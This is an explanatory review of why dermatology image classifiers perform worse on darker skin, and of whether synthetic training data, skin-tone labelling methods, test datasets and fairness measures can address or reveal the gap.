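# Synthetic versus real training data: classifier accuracy across skin tones and other groups

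## Why some skin tones are classified less accurately, and how synthetic data enters

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In dermatology, the picture is usually a photograph of a patch of skin, and the categories are diseases, or simply benign and malignant. Developers have trained most of these classifiers on photographs of light-skinned patients, and in several tests the classifiers have done worse on dark skin. One proposed remedy is synthetic data, which comes from a generator, a model trained to produce new records that resemble its training data. A generator could supply pictures of the kinds of patients missing from existing archives. Synthetic data might also let hospitals give outside researchers something useful while keeping patients' photographs private.

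Testing both hopes requires measuring accuracy for each subgroup, meaning a group of people who share a trait such as skin tone, sex, age or race. An overall average can hide poor accuracy for a subgroup. If 95% of the test images show light skin, a classifier that gets all of those right and every other image wrong still scores 95%.

### What happens on dark skin

A classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software feeds it a labelled image, compares the output with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The trained model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer sets boundaries that separate these lists by disease. Training strengthens whatever features reduce error on the images supplied, so it does not strengthen a feature that would help only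 with images missing from the training set.

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three skin-cancer algorithms on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics. They classified skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, from I (very light) to VI (very dark). The team matched patients of types V–VI with patients of types I–II by diagnosis, age, sex and date of photograph, so a difference in case mix cannot easily explain a difference in accuracy. DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin (roughly 34 of 49 and 11 of 48). ModelDerm flagged 41% and 12%. The third algorithm called most lesions benign whatever the skin tone, because the cut-off score chosen on its original data worked poorly on DDI.

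The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. All three algorithms had a lower AUROC on dark skin, and DeepDerm's fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies and found a smaller gap: 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. The test images probably explain part of the difference between these results. The Stanford lesions had all looked doubtful enough for a biopsy, and the Stanford comparison left out the middle of the skin-tone scale.

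### Why scarcity lowers accuracy, and when it does not

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a simple law for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set. With a, b and c as constants that may differ from group to group, it reads:

error for group g ≈ a · n_g^(−p) + b · n^(−q) + c

n_g is the number of training examples from group g, n is the number from all groups, and p and q are positive exponents. The a term shrinks only with more images from group g. The b term shrinks with more images from any group, since patients in every group have a border between lesion and skin. The constant c is a floor that more data of the same kind does not lower.

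If p is 0.5, a group with 100 images has an own-data error of a/10, and a group with 10,000 images has one of a/100. Another hundred images cut the small group's own-data error by almost a third and barely change the large group's. This is the statistical case for collecting images of scarce groups, and for generating them if collection fails. It also explains a theoretical result from Rolf and colleagues. When the constants are the same for all groups, the training set with the lowest error over the whole population contains a larger proportion of the minority than the population does. Giving extra weight to existing minority images also helps, though less than a better-composed dataset does. At Stanford, training methods of this general kind did not narrow DeepDerm's gap.

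How much this matters depends on the size of a relative to b, which varies a great deal. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) held the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this stage of training included any. A skin-lesion model lost almost 10% in accuracy on images from one source collection when this stage included none of them. They propose that a group's share matters when the model represents the groups differently. The further apart two groups' representations were among images with the same diagnosis, the more the groups' shares tended to affect accuracy. Differences in how an image was taken generally separated groups more than demographic differences did. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race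 did little, while balancing by imaging procedure or view added about three percentage points.

This is not necessarily good news for dark skin, because skin tone in a photograph differs from race in an X-ray. Skin tone changes the pixels directly, as a different camera would. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (King, 2025) reported that classifiers trained on a single band of skin types generally outperformed one trained on a mixture balanced across the bands, which suggests that images from a patient's own band contain information that images from other bands lack.

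Skin tone is also correlated with disease. Public archives consist largely of skin cancers, whereas a clinic in a poorer country mostly sees eczema, fungal infections and scabies, often on dark skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. The balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories) of a cancer-trained model fell from 0.62 to 0.21 when the diseases were unfamiliar. With disease held roughly constant, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, but it didn't consistently favor lighter skin, and the cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest group. The comparison is rough, because the tasks had different numbers of categories and the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting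 for dermatology condition distribution differences*, likewise found that a Google model's errors were associated with the type of condition but not with age, sex or skin type. Only 63 of their cases with a recorded skin type were of types V–VI, too few to rule out a moderate gap. Still, the two studies make it doubtful that adding pictures of the same few cancers on darker skin would be enough to close the accuracy gap.

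Some diseases may simply be harder to see on dark skin. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tested this by training one model on light skin and another on darker skin with equal numbers of images. According to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, each set had 150 images of two skin cancers, and the light-skin model was better at telling them apart on every measure. With so few images, this is weak evidence at most. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) points to low colour contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin as a mechanism. Models trained on a standard archive did worse on low-contrast images, but further training on a diverse set also narrowed that gap, so more diverse training data can reduce at least some of the difficulty.

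### Why more photographs are hard to get

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets into an archive of 1.1 million images and estimated that only 5.8% show skin of types V–VI, compared with a baseline of 43.8% among people who visit dermatologists worldwide. Few images had a recorded skin type, so a model inferred the type for most of them, and its errors affect the 5.8% estimate. The range of diseases shown on light skin has kept growing, while the range shown on types V–VI has stayed close to zero.

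*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) lists the usual causes: datasets come from a few regions, access to care is unequal, and lesions can blend into dark skin in photographs. The problem is worse for rare diseases, because a hospital may have only a handful of pictures, or none, from an underrepresented group. Daneshjou and colleagues searched ten years of biopsy records and found 207 usable images of skin types V–VI, 48 of them malignant.

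Label quality also limits classifier accuracy. A biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancer, but doctors do not biopsy most harmless spots, so many datasets rely on dermatologists' judgement of the photograph alone. In the Stanford study, dermatologists judging photographs identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Labels based on photographs are therefore less reliable for patients with dark skin, whose images are also scarcer.

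Privacy also limits the sharing of real images. Before Stanford released its images, four dermatologists checked them for faces, recognisable tattoos, distinctive jewellery and labels. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Alan Turing Institute for Britain's Royal Society, explains that European and American privacy rules restrict the sharing of personal records more generally, and that researchers may face a long series of approvals before they see any.

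A small amount of the right data helped considerably. When Daneshjou and colleagues continued training DeepDerm on a few hundred real photographs from DDI, its AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin. The third algorithm reached 0.74 and 0.77 after the same training. Any synthetic substitute should be compared with these results.

### How image generators work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two models trained against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other estimates which images in a mix of real and generated ones are real. Training uses each model's mistakes to improve the other, until the generated images are hard to tell from photographs.

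A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to real images, from a light speckle up to pure static, and the model learns to predict the noise at each level. To make a new image, the program starts from static and subtracts the predicted noise step by step. A disease label or a written description can steer each step towards a particular kind of image.

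Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model first compresses the image with a separate network, runs the noising and denoising on the compressed version, and then expands the result. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, compression reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000.

A hospital with a few hundred photographs cannot train such a model from scratch, but it can take one already trained on a vast collection of general images and adapt it in one of several ways.

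Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small new dataset. It may change all of the model's weights or only some of them. Classifiers can be fine-tuned too, and changing only some weights can work as well as changing them all. After Rikhye and colleagues added cases of rarer conditions, retraining their whole model gave 85% accuracy on clinic photographs, and retraining only the final layer gave 86%. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three.

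LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a rank-4 correction requires 8,000 new numbers instead of a million.

Textual inversion makes an image generator produce images like a few given examples. It does this by searching for a new entry in the prompt vocabulary, a list of numbers that acts like a word. The generator's weights stay the same, so the method can only produce what the generator is already able to draw.

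Inpainting replaces a chosen region of an existing picture with generated content that fits the rest. A researcher can add a lesion to a real photograph of dark skin, or keep a photographed lesion and generate new skin around it.

### Three uses of synthetic data

In augmentation, the developer trains a classifier on real and synthetic images together. The synthetic images can add examples of underrepresented groups. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* gives the example of a dataset skewed towards younger patients, for which a generator that takes age as an input can produce extra images of older ones. In replacement, the developer trains the classifier on synthetic images alone. In synthetic pretraining, the developer trains it on synthetic images first and real images afterwards. Jordon and colleagues similarly recommend that outside teams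 develop and compare methods on synthetic data, and that the chosen method then be tested, tuned or fully retrained on the real data.

van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, treat augmentation and private release as separate problems, and for good reason. A developer who augments already has the real photographs. The synthetic images need only add something useful to them, and where the generator has blurred or omitted a sign of disease, the photographs still show it. Under replacement there is no such backstop. If the generator leaves out the way a rash looks on very dark skin, the classifier has no other source for it.

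Augmentation and replacement also have different standards of success. Augmentation has to beat training on the real data alone, whereas replacement may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, when outside researchers would otherwise get no data. So a study in which adding synthetic images to real ones raised accuracy on dark skin does not show that a hospital could withhold the real images and get a similar result. Synthetic images that fail as a replacement may still be useful as a supplement. Jordon and colleagues are sceptical of replacement for finished products, and want any tool meant for real use to be evaluated on real data and, if necessary, fine-tuned on it.

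### What a data holder can release

*SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for a hospital that does want to keep its photographs private. The hospital trains a generator on the photographs, uses it to produce a synthetic dataset, and trains a classifier on that dataset. It can then publish the generator, the dataset or the classifier and keep the other two private.

Publishing the generator gives outsiders the most freedom, because they can produce as many images as they like, in any mixture of diseases it allows. It also gives an attacker the most information, including, for a diffusion model, the size of its errors at each denoising step. If only a fixed set of synthetic images is published, recipients can still inspect it and train classifiers of their own design, but an attacker is largely limited to comparing a known photograph with the published images, for instance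 by measuring how close the nearest one is. If only a classifier is published, outsiders can use it only for the task it was built for and never see the images behind it. Its outputs may still reveal information about the original patients, because models tend to be more confident about examples close to their training data.

The standard attack at all three points is membership inference, in which an attacker who already holds a record, such as a photograph of a particular person, tries to tell whether it was in the training data. If the dataset came from melanoma patients, learning that the photograph was in it effectively reveals the person's diagnosis.

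How well the attack works depends partly on what else the attacker knows. In Chung and colleagues' scheme, the weakest attacker has only the published product, a stronger one also has similar images from elsewhere, and the strongest has some of the real training images and knows they were used. Chung and colleagues tested the strongest attacker, which makes a low success rate more reassuring, though it covers only the attacks they ran.

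Jordon and colleagues warn that synthetic data is not private by default, since a generator can memorise and reproduce training images. They add that comparing a synthetic dataset with the real data cannot prove that it protects privacy, because a rigorous guarantee has to apply to the procedure that made the dataset. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by limiting how much adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of any given output.

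## How skin tone is recorded and which test sets exist

Comparing a classifier's accuracy on light and dark skin requires a skin-tone label for every test image, and most archives have none. In an earlier review of 232 studies of AI for skin cancer, only 1.3% described the patients' skin types, according to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Researchers usually add the labels afterwards, either by asking people to judge the photographs or by computing a number from the pixels. Both methods put many images in the wrong group, which changes the measured accuracy gap.

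### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. According to *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, it was first used to choose doses of ultraviolet light for phototherapy. People with type I skin always burn and never tan, type II burn easily and tan poorly, type III burn first and then tan, type IV burn little and tan easily, type V rarely burn and tan darkly, and type VI never burn. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* reports that the first version had only four types, for fairer skin, and that the two darker types were added later.

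Dermatology datasets now use the Fitzpatrick types as colour labels, often without asking the patient about sunburn. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well the types correspond to measured colour in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*. They recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, in roughly equal numbers from each type, and measured most of them with a colorimeter, a device that measures skin colour under controlled light. Colours varied widely within each type, and the types overlapped, especially types IV to VI. The design somewhat exaggerates the variation and overlap, because each patient had one type for the whole body, although a forehead and an inner arm can differ in colour.

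The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the ten-shade Monk scale with Google Research. A rater picks the shade closest to the skin. Weir and colleagues' raters did this separately for each part of the body, and the shades they picked matched the measured colours slightly better than the Fitzpatrick types, though still loosely. There is no detailed public account of how Monk chose or spaced the shades.

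### Computing skin tone from pixels

The individual typology angle, or ITA, needs no human rater. Software converts the image to a colour system with three numbers per pixel: L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. It then averages L* and b* over the skin and computes

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The factor 180/π converts the angle to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Researchers commonly divide the range at 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30° and treat the six bands as Fitzpatrick types I to VI. The original bands ran only from "very light" to "tan", and Weir and colleagues note that they came from about 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry.

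A patch of skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has a ratio of 20/15 and an ITA of about 53°, which is light (type II). If shade dims the patch evenly by 44%, slightly less than one stop of camera exposure, the standard conversion formulas give L* = 55 and b* of about 12.4. ITA falls to about 22°, which is tan (type IV). ITA is most sensitive to lightness when L* is near 50. With b* at 15, one point of lightness moves ITA by 1.4° at L* = 70 and by 3.8° at L* = 50.

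*Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) tested ITA on 920 patches of healthy skin from smartphone photographs. ITA matched the dermatologists' skin type for 22.9% of the patches, while labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. The average angle fell only from 49° for type I to 44° for type IV. One type I patch in shadow had an ITA of −7°, which put it in type V, and a type V patch in bright light had an ITA of 59°, which put it in type I.

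Some of this mismatch would remain even in perfect light, because Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun and ITA describes its colour. But Weir and colleagues found poor agreement even between ITA values when some came from a colorimeter and others from close-up images of the same spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two methods scored between 0.00 and 0.19, while repeated colorimeter readings scored 0.98. Cameras and lighting must therefore cause much of the error. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) also cites a comparison in which four ways of estimating skin colour from such images gave substantially different answers.

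### How often annotators agree

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs from two online atlases. Two to five annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI judged the skin type in each image. On 312 images that a dermatologist had also labelled, the annotators chose the same type as the dermatologist 25% to 59% of the time, depending on the type, and did worst on types III and IV. Between 71% and 85% of their labels were within one step of the dermatologist's, but a one-step difference can move an image from type II to type III, and so from the light group to the middle one.

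In Weir and colleagues' study, labels from a newer crowd, many of them medical students, matched the type from the patient's own questionnaire for 55.8% of lesions, compared with exact matches on about a third of the images in Groh and colleagues' test. Agreement was best at the ends of the scale (74% for type I and 80% for type VI) and worst for type IV (36%). Two raters who saw the patients in person and used the Monk scale agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When one of them later rated photographs taken in white light, the ratings averaged 0.7 of a shade lighter.

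Rating errors also depend on the annotator and the person being rated. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated the faces of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. Each annotator was consistent from one rating to the next, but agreement between them was moderate to low, and patients who described their own skin as darker tended to get lighter ratings. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers from two regions and crowd workers rated images that Monk had also labelled. Weir and colleagues cite evidence that Monk ratings vary with the annotator's region, and that the race of the rater and of the person pictured affects ratings even when measured lightness is the same.

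Labelling errors usually make a real accuracy gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of light-skin images and 60% of dark-skin images, and a fifth of the images in each group belong in the other. Measured accuracy will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Errors that follow a pattern can also create an apparent gap. If annotators label shadowed photographs as dark skin, for example, the "dark" group will contain more poorly lit pictures, and a classifier that is less accurate in bad lighting will appear less accurate on dark skin.

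### What a single light-to-dark axis leaves out

Fitzpatrick types, Monk shades and ITA place skin on a single scale from light to dark. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) points out that people also differ in hue, and that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent tone by more than one Monk shade. ITA gives the same value, 53°, for the patch in the example above and for a darker, less yellow patch with L* = 60 and b* = 7.5. ITA also ignores a*, the redness of the skin. Redness is a main sign of inflammation, and Daneshjou and colleagues note that it is hard to capture in photographs of dark skin.

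The contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin may matter more than skin tone itself. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that images span a much wider range on measures that include this contrast than on measures of skin colour alone.

More detailed scales are harder to use. Weir and colleagues also tried a Pantone guide with 138 swatches, which separates yellow from red undertones, and agreement between the two raters fell to 0.37 for undertone and 0.45 for depth of colour. The choice of scale can also affect how fair a classifier appears. When Weir and colleagues ran an open melanoma classifier on 587 benign lesions, its scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and lesions on Monk shades 8 and 9 tended to get higher cancer scores. Only 38 lesions had those two shades, so the finding needs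 repeating, but a test that used Fitzpatrick types alone might have missed it.

### The test sets

Images in dermatology test sets are either clinical photographs, taken with an ordinary camera or phone, or dermoscopic images, taken with a dermatoscope. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own light that shows structures inside a mole that a normal photograph does not. The counts below come from Groh and colleagues for Fitzpatrick17k, Daneshjou and colleagues for DDI, Alipour and colleagues for PAD-UFES-20, and Kunwor and colleagues for the totals of HAM10000 and ISIC 2019. The SCIN counts come from *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) and cover only eczema and psoriasis.

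| Test set | Kind of image | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | No type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | Clinical, from online atlases | 7,755 | 6,089 | 2,168 | 565 |
| DDI | Clinical, biopsied lesions | 208 | 241 | 207 | 0 |
| SCIN (eczema, psoriasis) | Patients' own photographs | 213 | 224 | 104 | Not counted |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Clinical, smartphone | 1,029 | 454 | 11 | 804 |
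| HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | – | – | – | 10,015 |
| ISIC 2019 | Dermoscopic | – | – | – | 25,331 |

Fitzpatrick17k has the most images of dark skin and the widest range of diseases, with 114 conditions, but 25 of them have no type VI image. Its diagnoses come from the atlases, and nobody knows how many were confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist who checked 504 images for Groh and colleagues judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled. Most of the rest were uncertain. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026) cites label noise of more than 30% in the dataset. That would be consistent with the 3.4% if the higher figure counts every image that was not clearly diagnostic.

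Fitzpatrick17k also contains duplicates, which *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) studied by comparing every pair of images. If the training set contains near-copies of test images, a classifier can score well by memorizing them. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used an audit's list to remove duplicates, which left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. Among about 3,200 images that also have detailed descriptions of the lesion, removing duplicates cut the light-skin images by 23% and the dark-skin images by 43%, from 424 to 242. Those descriptions come from *SkinCon* (2023), which also had to filter out pictures that did not show skin. The expert-verified subset of Fitzpatrick17k has only 364 images.

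DDI, the Stanford set of biopsied lesions, is much smaller and cleaner. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from visit notes and photographs. The sample is roughly balanced by tone, with 49 malignant lesions on light skin, 74 on medium and 48 on dark. Daneshjou and colleagues matched the light and dark groups but not the medium group, so comparisons with the medium group are less reliable. The released labels combine types V and VI, so nobody can test them separately. Many diseases also have too few images to test separately. Carrión and Norouzi sorted the lesions into 65 disease categories, 25 of which had only one image.

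DDI is of little use for testing classifiers on rashes, because doctors seldom biopsy rashes for cancer. SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, fills part of this gap. Its developers recruited contributors through web search advertisements. After cleaning, it has 6,517 images from 3,061 people, mostly showing conditions other than tumours. It is suitable for testing classifiers on inflammatory disease in photographs like those patients take themselves. But subgroups can be small, and only 18 of the psoriasis images show skin types V–VI.

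PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection, is useful for testing cancer detection in smartphone photographs of light and medium skin but nearly useless for dark skin. Mexia Diaz and colleagues used a version of it as an outside test of classifiers trained on Fitzpatrick17k. That version had six malignant images of skin types V–VI, so one more missed cancer would lower the detection rate for that group by 17 percentage points.

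Skin-cancer classifiers are usually trained on HAM10000 and the ISIC archive, which don't record skin type. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* estimates that most HAM10000 images show types I–II, leaving too few images of other types for firm conclusions about dark skin. The newer MILK10k set has 5,240 pairs of dermoscopic and clinical images and its own six-step tone scale. Only 111 of its lesions, about 2%, fall in the two darkest steps.

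A result on one of these sets therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. For example, finding no accuracy gap between skin tones on dermoscopic images of moles does not show that a phone app will recognise eczema on dark skin. Fitzpatrick17k is the only set in the table that has many images of both cancers and inflammatory conditions and gives a skin type for nearly every image, but its labels are the least reliable.

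### How accuracy on dark skin has changed

In the first DDI tests, from 2022, the classifiers did poorly even on light skin. The three algorithms had reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their own test data but scored 0.56 to 0.67 on DDI. DeepDerm fell to chance level on dark skin, ModelDerm scored 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark, and the model trained on HAM10000 scored 0.72 and 0.57. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, the gap between light and dark skin disappeared for ModelDerm but remained for the other two. ModelDerm's training data included Asian patients, while the other two were trained mostly on data from white patients. This is only weak evidence about the effect of diverse data, because the three algorithms differ in many ways.

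Groh and colleagues trained classifiers on different ranges of skin types and found that these were most accurate on skin close to that in their training data. A model trained only on types I–II identified the right condition, out of 114, in 15.9% of type III images and 9.0% of type VI images. A model trained only on types V–VI did best on type IV, at 12.9%, and worst on type I, at 4.4%. When they trained on a random mixture, accuracy followed no consistent order by skin type. It was 15.8% for type I, 28.9% for type V and 15.5% for type VI.

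Classifiers trained on DDI itself no longer do worst on dark skin. Carrión and Norouzi report 83.3% accuracy on light skin, 74.6% on medium and 89.7% on dark for a baseline trained only on real images. These figures aren't directly comparable because the groups contain different proportions of cancer. Calling every lesion in DDI benign would be right for 76% of light-skin images, 69% of medium and 77% of dark. The baseline is more accurate than that by 7, 5 and 13 points, so its low score on medium skin partly reflects that group's higher share of cancers. Each round of testing also had only about 41 dark-skin images.

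*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose AI models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 656 DDI images in early 2026. The models listed three diagnoses for each image and earned 3 points if the right one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing. On malignant lesions, Gemini averaged 2.10 on light skin, 2.09 on medium and 0.65 on dark. ChatGPT averaged 1.37, 1.45 and 0.69. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve accuracy. Gemini also listed a cancer for 77% of the benign lesions, so its better results on light skin came with many false alarms.

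Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline on MILK10k. They tested 92 lesions from each of five tone groups. From dermoscopic images alone, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis among its top three for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. It correctly classified lesions as benign or malignant 63% of the time in the darkest group, 55% in the lightest, and 56% overall. About half the sample was malignant, so the overall accuracy was close to guessing, and a model at that level cannot show much of a gap between groups.

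Results for the older ChatGPT-4o also conflict. A 2025 study summarised in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that its accuracy at detecting melanoma was 71% on types I–II and 42% on types V–VI, but *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports similar performance on the two groups. Similar accuracy may not mean that a model works the same way on both. In the 2026 paper, adding purple dots, like a surgeon's pen marks, to pictures of plain skin changed the predictions of another model, OpenFlamingo. When the model was first given worked examples, the dots stopped affecting its predictions for light skin but still affected those for dark skin.

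## What it means for synthetic data to be fair to a group

Suppose a hospital trains a skin-cancer classifier on real photographs and gets 90% accuracy on light skin and 70% on dark skin. The hospital then retrains it on each of two synthetic datasets instead. Set A gives 85% on light skin and 68% on dark skin, and set B gives 92% and 71%. Set A narrows the gap between the groups from 20 points to 17 but lowers accuracy for both, while set B widens the gap to 21 points but raises accuracy for both. Which set is fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap or by each group's accuracy.

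### The measures

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The accuracy gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. *FairDisCo* (Du, Hers and colleagues, 2022) divides the lowest group accuracy by the highest and calls the result predictive quality disparity (PQD). Despite the name, a higher PQD is fairer, and a PQD of 1 means accuracy is equal across groups.

| Training data | Light skin | Dark skin | Accuracy gap | Worst-group accuracy | PQD |
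|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 70% | 0.78 |
| Set A | 85% | 68% | 17 points | 68% | 0.80 |
| Set B | 92% | 71% | 21 points | 71% | 0.77 |

Set A does better on the accuracy gap and PQD, but set B has higher worst-group accuracy. PQD also depends on overall accuracy. A 10-point gap gives a PQD of 0.89 when the group accuracies are 90% and 80%, but 0.80 when they are 50% and 40%.

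Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose the hospital uses the classifier trained on real photographs to test 100 patients from each group, and 20 in each group have cancer. On light skin the classifier catches 16 of the 20 cancers and wrongly flags 6 of the 80 benign lesions. On dark skin it catches 8 cancers and wrongly flags 18 benign lesions. Accuracy is still 90% on light skin and 70% on dark skin.

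Du and colleagues adapted two more measures for tasks with several diagnoses and several skin types. DPM compares how often each group receives each diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. For each diagnosis, the lowest group's rate is divided by the highest group's, and DPM is the average of these ratios. The hospital's classifier flags 22% of patients with light skin and 26% of those with dark skin, so the ratio is 0.85 for cancer and 0.95 for benign lesions, and the DPM is 0.90. That is nearly fair by this measure, even though the classifier misses three times as many cancers on dark skin. A classifier that got every image in DDI right would score lower, about 0.83, because 31% of the medium-skin images show cancers but only 23% of the dark-skin ones do.

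EOM applies the same calculation to true-positive rates. The true-positive rate for a diagnosis is the proportion of patients with that diagnosis whom the classifier identifies correctly. In the hospital example, the classifier detects 80% of cancers in one group and 40% in the other, a ratio of 0.50. The ratio for benign lesions is 0.84, so EOM, the average of the two ratios, is 0.67. A classifier that caught only 30% of the cancers in both groups would still have a ratio of 1 for cancer. Readers therefore need the detection rates to interpret a rise in EOM, such as the one from 69.6% to 86.6% that Carrión and Norouzi report on DDI.

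Underdiagnosis means labelling a sick person healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that X-ray classifiers consistently underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups more often than other patients. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between groups in the proportion of sick people labelled healthy. In the hospital example, it is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points, which is twice the accuracy gap.

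Part of such a gap may come from the cut-off score. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that a standard model gave the label "no finding" to Black patients more often than to white patients, both wrongly among the sick and correctly among the healthy. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups. Different cut-offs might narrow such an underdiagnosis gap without any synthetic images. A study that attributes a smaller gap to synthetic images should therefore choose cut-offs in the same way for every training set.

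Some fairness criteria also conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that if a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal error rates across groups and risk scores that mean the same thing in every group.

### The levelling-down objection

Set A narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off, which is called levelling down. In *Equality and Priority* (1997), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if inequality is bad in itself, blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help no blind person.

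Most egalitarians can reply that they value well-being as well as equality, so they too would call the blinding, or set A, worse overall. Parfit thought this reply missed the point, because the objection is that such a change is not good in any way. Larry Temkin argued in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thought it gets its force from the principle that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for someone, and that this principle has counterexamples. Parfit (2012) answered in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection does not need such a general principle. An outcome might be better even though it benefits nobody, as when wrongdoers receive a deserved punishment, and it could still be implausible that shared misfortune is better in any way. Parfit considered the objection forceful but not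 decisive.

Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, not relative to other people. Parfit compares this to climbers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, whether or not anyone is below them. On this view, set A has no advantages. Set B improves on the real data, but if the groups are of equal size, a third set that gave 90% and 73% would be better still, because the total gain would be the same and all of it would go to the patients whom the classifier serves worst.

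*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains how software comes to level down, using the example of a lung-cancer classifier that misses more cancers in Black patients. Its developers can flag more of the doubtful cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, they can close the rest of the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which does nothing for Black patients. Software that maximises accuracy subject to equal detection rates tends to flag more Black patients and miss more cancers in white patients at the same time. This is because accuracy falls least when the software changes the predictions the classifier is least sure of, and both groups have some of those.

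In image classification, fairness methods can lower accuracy for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of existing methods on photographs of celebrities and found that they lowered accuracy for both men and women. Large image classifiers can label nearly every training image correctly, so the training data shows hardly any accuracy gap between groups for a fairness method to correct. The gap appears on new images, and one way to shrink it is to make the classifier worse for every group. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on chest X-rays, three methods reached equal error rates only with large drops in AUROC.

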